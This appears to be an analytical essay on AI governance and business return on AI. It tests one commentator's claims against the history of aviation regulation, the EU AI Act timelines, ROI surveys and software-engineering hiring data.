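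Arthur Maccabe, a computing specialist at the University of Arizona, doubted that governments could ever keep up with AI. He preferred self-regulation by industry, with advice from professional societies, and regarded government rules as a last resort. His model was the National Futures Association, which polices the American derivatives industry.

Engrav's test is useful, and some of Rao's colleagues think along similar lines. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI is here to stay. How Do We Govern It?*, Ramayya Krishnan, the dean of Rao's college, advises governments not to regulate the technology itself and wants existing agencies to acquire the skills to oversee AI in their own fields. Applying her test doesn't always lead to inaction, however. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)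 can govern AI in aircraft and air traffic control under its present powers, but must fill gaps in areas such as software testing and pilot licensing.

Maccabe's example, the National Futures Association, is weaker than it looks. The association works under a federal regulator, and the law requires most firms that trade derivatives for the public to join. Companies that sell chatbots face nothing similar, so they can leave a voluntary code they dislike.

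### The comparison with aviation

Rao offers air safety as a model for AI. In his account, early commercial flying had many preventable accidents. Experts learned from them, and mandatory licences, repair-station certificates and manufacturing standards followed. Better technology, such as radar, also helped. Flying eventually became the safest way to travel, and he thinks AI could become similarly safe.

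He dates the founding of the FAA to 1926, which is wrong by 32 years. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act that year, putting civil aviation under a new Aeronautics Branch of the Department of Commerce, according to the FAA's account of its origins. The FAA's *A Historical Perspective* explains that Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency with an act of 23 August 1958, after several mid-air collisions and with jet airliners about to enter service. The agency got its present name in 1967, according to Kennedy, writing for History.com.

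The mistake doesn't ruin the comparison, because binding rules did begin in 1926. On 31 December the new branch issued regulations that required licences for aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce and for their pilots, with a $500 fine for failing to apply. Officials certified the first aircraft design three months later. Industry leaders had asked for the law because they believed aeroplanes could not reach their full commercial potential without federal action.

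That history is a stronger argument for regulation than Rao makes. He wants companies to earn the public's trust, with some regulation as well, but airlines earned it under a system that could ground unsafe aircraft and unlicensed pilots. Three decades of weaker arrangements had also failed to prevent the collisions that led to the 1958 act.

AI companies could also copy a practice from aviation without waiting for a law. Airlines and manufacturers share details of even minor incidents so that everyone can learn from them, according to the Carnegie Mellon article, in which Martial Hebert and Reva Schwartz compare AI with air travel.

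The comparison with aircraft certification has limits. An aircraft certificate applies to a fixed design, and the manufacturer needs approval for significant changes, whereas Rao complains that AI tools change every two weeks. AI errors can also be harder to notice than a plane crash, since a customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund may never find out. Regulators would therefore have to require companies to test again after updates and to look for unreported errors.

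### Rules that bind companies now

The EU's AI Act, the broadest AI law in force, covers companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including AI for hiring, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and 2028 for other high-risk systems. The delay gives some support to Maccabe's view that regulators can't keep pace. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS.

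Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has given people a right to know when they are talking to a chatbot and required companies to label deepfakes, as Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* notes. The Act also requires developers to report some serious incidents, similar to the practice in aviation, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that a narrow reading would let important incidents go unreported.

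In the United States, companies must mainly follow older laws, such as those on discrimination and consumer protection, and a growing number of state laws on AI. A company that operates only there may have no specific duty to involve a person in AI decisions. In the EU, the AI Act's postponed rules will require developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible and to help the people doing it stay aware of automation bias.

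## Measuring the return and deciding what happens to jobs

Testing and human review cost money, so a company also has to work out whether a system is worth paying for. The usual measure is return on investment (ROI), which compares a project's gains with its costs. According to his Carnegie Mellon University page, Rao told InformationWeek in January 2025 that the three main difficulties companies have with ROI are measuring, realising and maintaining it.

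While at PwC, Rao wrote in *Solving AI’s ROI problem. It’s not that easy* (2021) that many organisations struggled even to define the ROI of AI, and that some did not recover their investment. ChatGPT appeared sixteen months later, so generative AI did not create the problem.

### Measuring against a baseline

Rao gives the example of a task that used to take three hours and now takes half an hour. The time saved is easy to measure only if the company knows how long the task really took before. He therefore wants a baseline of human performance, a measurement of how well and how fast people did the work before AI.

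The remaining numbers in this example are illustrative. A team that does the task 40 times a month saves 100 hours. If someone spends 45 minutes checking each result, checking takes 30 hours and the net saving is 70 hours. The table shows how the result changes if the three-hour figure was only a manager's guess.

| True time per task before AI | Hours saved before checking | Hours saved after checking |
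|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 100 | 70 |
| 2 hours | 60 | 30 |
| 1 hour 15 minutes | 30 | 0 |

A one-hour error in the baseline removes more than half of the saving. The error is also hard to correct later, because nobody can time the old method properly once people work with the tool. In CTO Magazine's *AI value gap*, an interviewee reports that 14% of the people surveyed saw great value from AI but only a slight ROI, because they had never defined what they were measuring against.

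The measured saving also depends on whose work the company times. An experienced employee might have needed an hour and a half and a newcomer four and a half, which still averages three. With the tool, including checking, both need an hour and a quarter. The newcomer saves more than three hours and the experienced employee only 15 minutes, so a trial with only new staff would greatly exaggerate the benefit. The company also needs a baseline for accuracy. A tool that gets 4% of cases wrong is an improvement if people got 5% wrong, but worse than what it replaces if they got 1% wrong.

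*Assessing AI Impact* (Shore, 2026) separates the evaluation of an AI method from the continuing measurement of employees' performance. This is sensible because employees who expect managers to use the baseline against them have a reason to change their pace while being timed.

### Why saved hours are not yet money

The 70 hours saved do not show up in the company's accounts. Shared among five people, they come to about 40 minutes each per working day, and the company pays the same salaries as before, plus the price of the software. To realise the return, managers have to use the time to cut overtime, leave a vacancy unfilled or take on more work. At an hour and a quarter per task, the 120 hours that used to produce 40 tasks would now produce 96, but the extra 56 earn nothing unless there is demand for them.

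The return is easier to measure when the software replaces an outside bill, because nobody has to guess how the company would have used saved hours. Domino's spends $20 to $30 a week on AI agents that track competitors' prices, where it used to pay a consulting team thousands of dollars a month, according to Stoller (2026), in *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix*. The figures come from Brainbase Labs, which runs the agents and has an interest in making them look good.

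Surveys suggest that many companies become more efficient with AI without earning more from it. In *The hidden ROI of AI*, Ammanath and Rowan (2026) describe a Deloitte survey in which 66% of organisations reported better efficiency and productivity. Only 20% were increasing revenue through AI, although 74% hoped to. PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries between September and November 2025 and published the results in January 2026. According to State of AI's *PwC AI Research*, 56% reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and 12% reported both. The two surveys are compatible because a company can work faster without earning more or spending less.

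A count by the AI-Driven Enterprise (AIDE) Institute of nearly 17,000 AI projects at S&P 500 companies looks much worse. Stoller reports that only 3% of the projects had a reported financial result. But that averages about one project per company, out of about 34, and a company with one success could truthfully tell PwC that AI had raised its revenue. Other projects may also have paid off without anyone publishing the result.

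Paul Cheek, the MIT professor who runs AIDE, blames uneven adoption. Engineers may finish their part much sooner, then wait for a legal or finance department that works at its old speed. If a contract takes three hours to draft and the lawyers then take ten days with it, drafting it in half an hour hardly changes when the customer can sign.

Correcting the AI's work also takes time. In Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI*, 85% of employees say they save between one and seven hours a week, but rework uses up 37% of the time saved, a little more than the 30% that checking takes in the example above. These figures call for some caution, because Workday sells personnel and finance software and people are not very good at estimating their own time. An earlier study of about 25,000 workers, by economists in Chicago and Copenhagen, found a much smaller gain. AI users saved 3% of their time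 on average, or roughly five hours a month, as Futurism reports, and only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached their pay. The study predates today's agents, so the saving is probably larger now.

The chief economist of the asset manager Apollo went further in October 2026, writing that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the 12% in PwC's survey, though gains at a few companies could easily fail to show up in figures for the whole economy.

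PwC argues that the companies that gain most from AI prepare better. In its *Want ROI from AI?* (2026), the companies it rates most "AI fit" get 7.2 times as much AI-driven revenue and efficiency as the others. The rating covers strategy, data, workforce and governance, and PwC sells advice on all four. Well-run companies might also have done better with any new technology.

### Keeping the return

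A company's return can shrink over time. The supplier may raise its price, or an update may produce drafts that take longer to check. If checking time rises from 45 minutes to 75, the monthly saving in the example falls from 70 hours to 50. Gains can also grow as employees learn which tasks to give the tool, so a single measurement soon after launch can overstate or understate the later return.

Maintenance takes time. The tool in the example saves 840 hours a year. If it needed as much testing as the online shop's chatbot, testing it every three months would take almost half of that time, and testing it every two weeks would take about three times as many hours as it saves. A company with only 40 such tasks a month would need a much smaller test, or should perhaps not use the tool.

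### Augmentation or replacement

In his August 2025 commentary for Fortune, Rao argues against employing fewer people, which is the quickest way to turn saved hours into money. He writes that companies that even consider replacing people because AI is faster and cheaper are "headed towards oblivion". He prefers augmentation, which means using AI to help people do their work. He is skeptical of companies that hope to write software with fewer people, saying they need skilled software engineers "and always will".

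He gives no example of a company that replaced its staff and failed. He also has a stake in the question, though that does not make him wrong. He sits on the board of Roots Automation, whose "Digital Coworker" is easier to sell to a nervous workforce if people believe in augmentation.

Research at MIT partly supports Rao. LaMontagne, writing for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that replacing workers on a large scale would probably cost too much, and that companies get the best results when they train people to treat AI as an assistant. The interviewer in CTO Magazine cites a report that companies are already cutting staff because they expect AI to be valuable, and companies that do this lose their experienced reviewers before they have seen any benefit.

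Large employers are taking that risk anyway. MIT IDE's *Improving employee skills with AI* lists 21,000 job cuts at Oracle, 8,000 at Meta and 4,000 planned at Cisco. The companies linked all these cuts to AI, but the purpose was at least partly to free money for AI investment, so the cuts don't prove that software has taken over the work. There is also no sign yet that AI is wiping out jobs altogether.

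A company can easily end up with both augmentation and replacement, though Rao treats them as alternatives. In the example, the tool helps everyone who uses it, and the team can do 96 tasks in the 120 hours it used to need for 40. If customers want only 60, the work takes 75 hours, and the company needs fewer people even though it didn't intend to replace anyone. Employment falls unless demand grows as fast as output per person.

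### Tracing Rao's figures

As evidence that something is already going wrong, Rao cites an unnamed "recent report" that demand for software engineers has dropped 34% since a peak in 2021. The closest match is the job site Indeed's index of American software vacancies, which FRED publishes as *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*. The index was 66.04 on 7 February 2025, with 1 February 2020 set at 100, which is a 34% fall from the level just before the pandemic rather than from a 2021 peak.

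If this was Rao's source, he gave the wrong baseline, and the fall from the peak was far larger. Gergely's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*, a 2025 issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, found 3.5 times fewer vacancies than at the peak in mid-2022, a fall of about 71%. NFER's *A narrowing pipeline?* found a similar slump in Britain, where weekly adverts for software jobs fell from around 40,000 in 2021/22 to 14,000 in 2024/25.

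Most of the drop probably had little to do with AI. Gergely attributes it mainly to the end of near-zero interest rates, which had made it cheap to fund startups, and adds that companies had hired too many engineers in 2021 and 2022. An American tax change made developers more expensive, but it can't explain the slump in Britain and France. Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025) also connects the fall in technology vacancies with rising interest rates. The decline started before ChatGPT existed. Gergely thinks AI contributed somewhat, because large companies waited to see how productive it would make their staff. The figure is therefore poor evidence that companies were replacing engineers with AI, though Rao uses it that way.

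His other figure is easier to trace. He credits the recruitment company Randstad for the finding that just over a third of employees had received AI training in the past year. Randstad's *AI skills gap widens* puts the number at 35%, from a survey of 12,429 people in 15 markets in August 2024, so it was a year old when he used it. He cites it as a sign that the technology industry lacks people to work on AI projects. But Randstad surveyed workers in general, and we can learn little about the supply of AI engineers from whether an accountant has taken a course in using a chatbot. Randstad also has a commercial interest in reporting skills shortages, because it makes its money by filling vacancies.

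### Will companies always need engineers?

AI can do much more of an engineer's work than it could when Rao first wrote about return on investment. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and changes software from plain-language instructions. Developers can leave much of the coding to such agents and concentrate on what the product should do.

So far, demand for engineers has risen alongside them. Indeed Hiring Lab found that American software vacancies grew by almost 15% between that release and June 2026, while vacancies overall fell by 7%. Software vacancies were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Allwork.Space's *AI Projects Are Driving Demand for Software Engineers, Not Cuts* (2026) reports that demand was at its highest in more than three years, according to TrueUp, which tracks openings at 9,000 technology companies. Neither count proves that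 AI caused the recovery.

The best argument for Rao's position comes from history. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, calculates that real software output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025. The number of developers still grew, because cheaper software created more demand and total output increased even faster than output per developer. If that continues, better tools will keep engineers in work.

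This pattern may not continue, and the hiring figures can't show that it always will. Earlier tools made programmers faster, but a programmer still had to write the program. If agents multiplied each engineer's output by ten within a few years, demand for software would have to grow tenfold in the same time to keep everyone employed.

Current hiring figures are also much worse for beginners. At 12 large technology companies, hiring of new graduates and other entry-level staff has fallen by about 65% since 2019, according to data from the investment firm SignalFire in Northeastern University's *Big tech quietly stopped hiring junior coders and the data proves it*. At early-stage startups the drop is about 76%. Engineering hiring as a whole fell by only 11% at the large companies, and the startups hired 7% more engineers in 2025 than in 2019. Senior roles account for 71% of the past year's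 increase in software vacancies, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

The largest technology companies now hire 25% fewer people than in 2019. Engineers' share of that hiring rose from 46% to 55%, according to SignalFire, but the companies still hire about 10% fewer engineers. Channel Dive presents the larger share as a sign of resilience, but the share rose because hiring of designers and product managers fell further than hiring of engineers.

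AI is probably not the only reason companies avoid beginners, since companies short of money also prefer people who need no training. Rao's claim holds up in 2026 for experienced engineers but fails for many who hoped to join them. Companies that rely on skilled engineers to check AI's code also need juniors, because today's juniors are the only source of senior engineers in ten years' time.

### Is training a waste?

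Rao's commentary is least convincing on training. He complains that too few employees get any, but then calls company spending on it "totally wasteful" because nobody can predict the ROI. Elsewhere he says the public should be taught about the dangers of AI, and he teaches on a certificate course for managers.

He may mean that companies waste money on the wrong kind of training, because courses about particular tools can be out of date within months. He doesn't say so, but he does say in the same passage that workers must "learn how to learn", a skill that would last longer.

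An unpredictable return can still be a good one. A course that costs $1,000 per employee might have one chance in four of saving ten hours a month for a year. If the company can put those hours to use at $50 each, success is worth $6,000 and the average return is $1,500. Rao's reasoning would also rule out most spending on AI itself, since he calls the return on the industry's investments hard to predict.

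Companies may be training the wrong people. Journal of Accountancy's *AI speeds up work but fails to deliver real business value* reports that 66% of leaders call skills training a top priority, but only 37% of the employees who do the most rework say they get any. A company can test whether training would reduce their rework by training half of a team first and comparing both halves with the baseline after three months.
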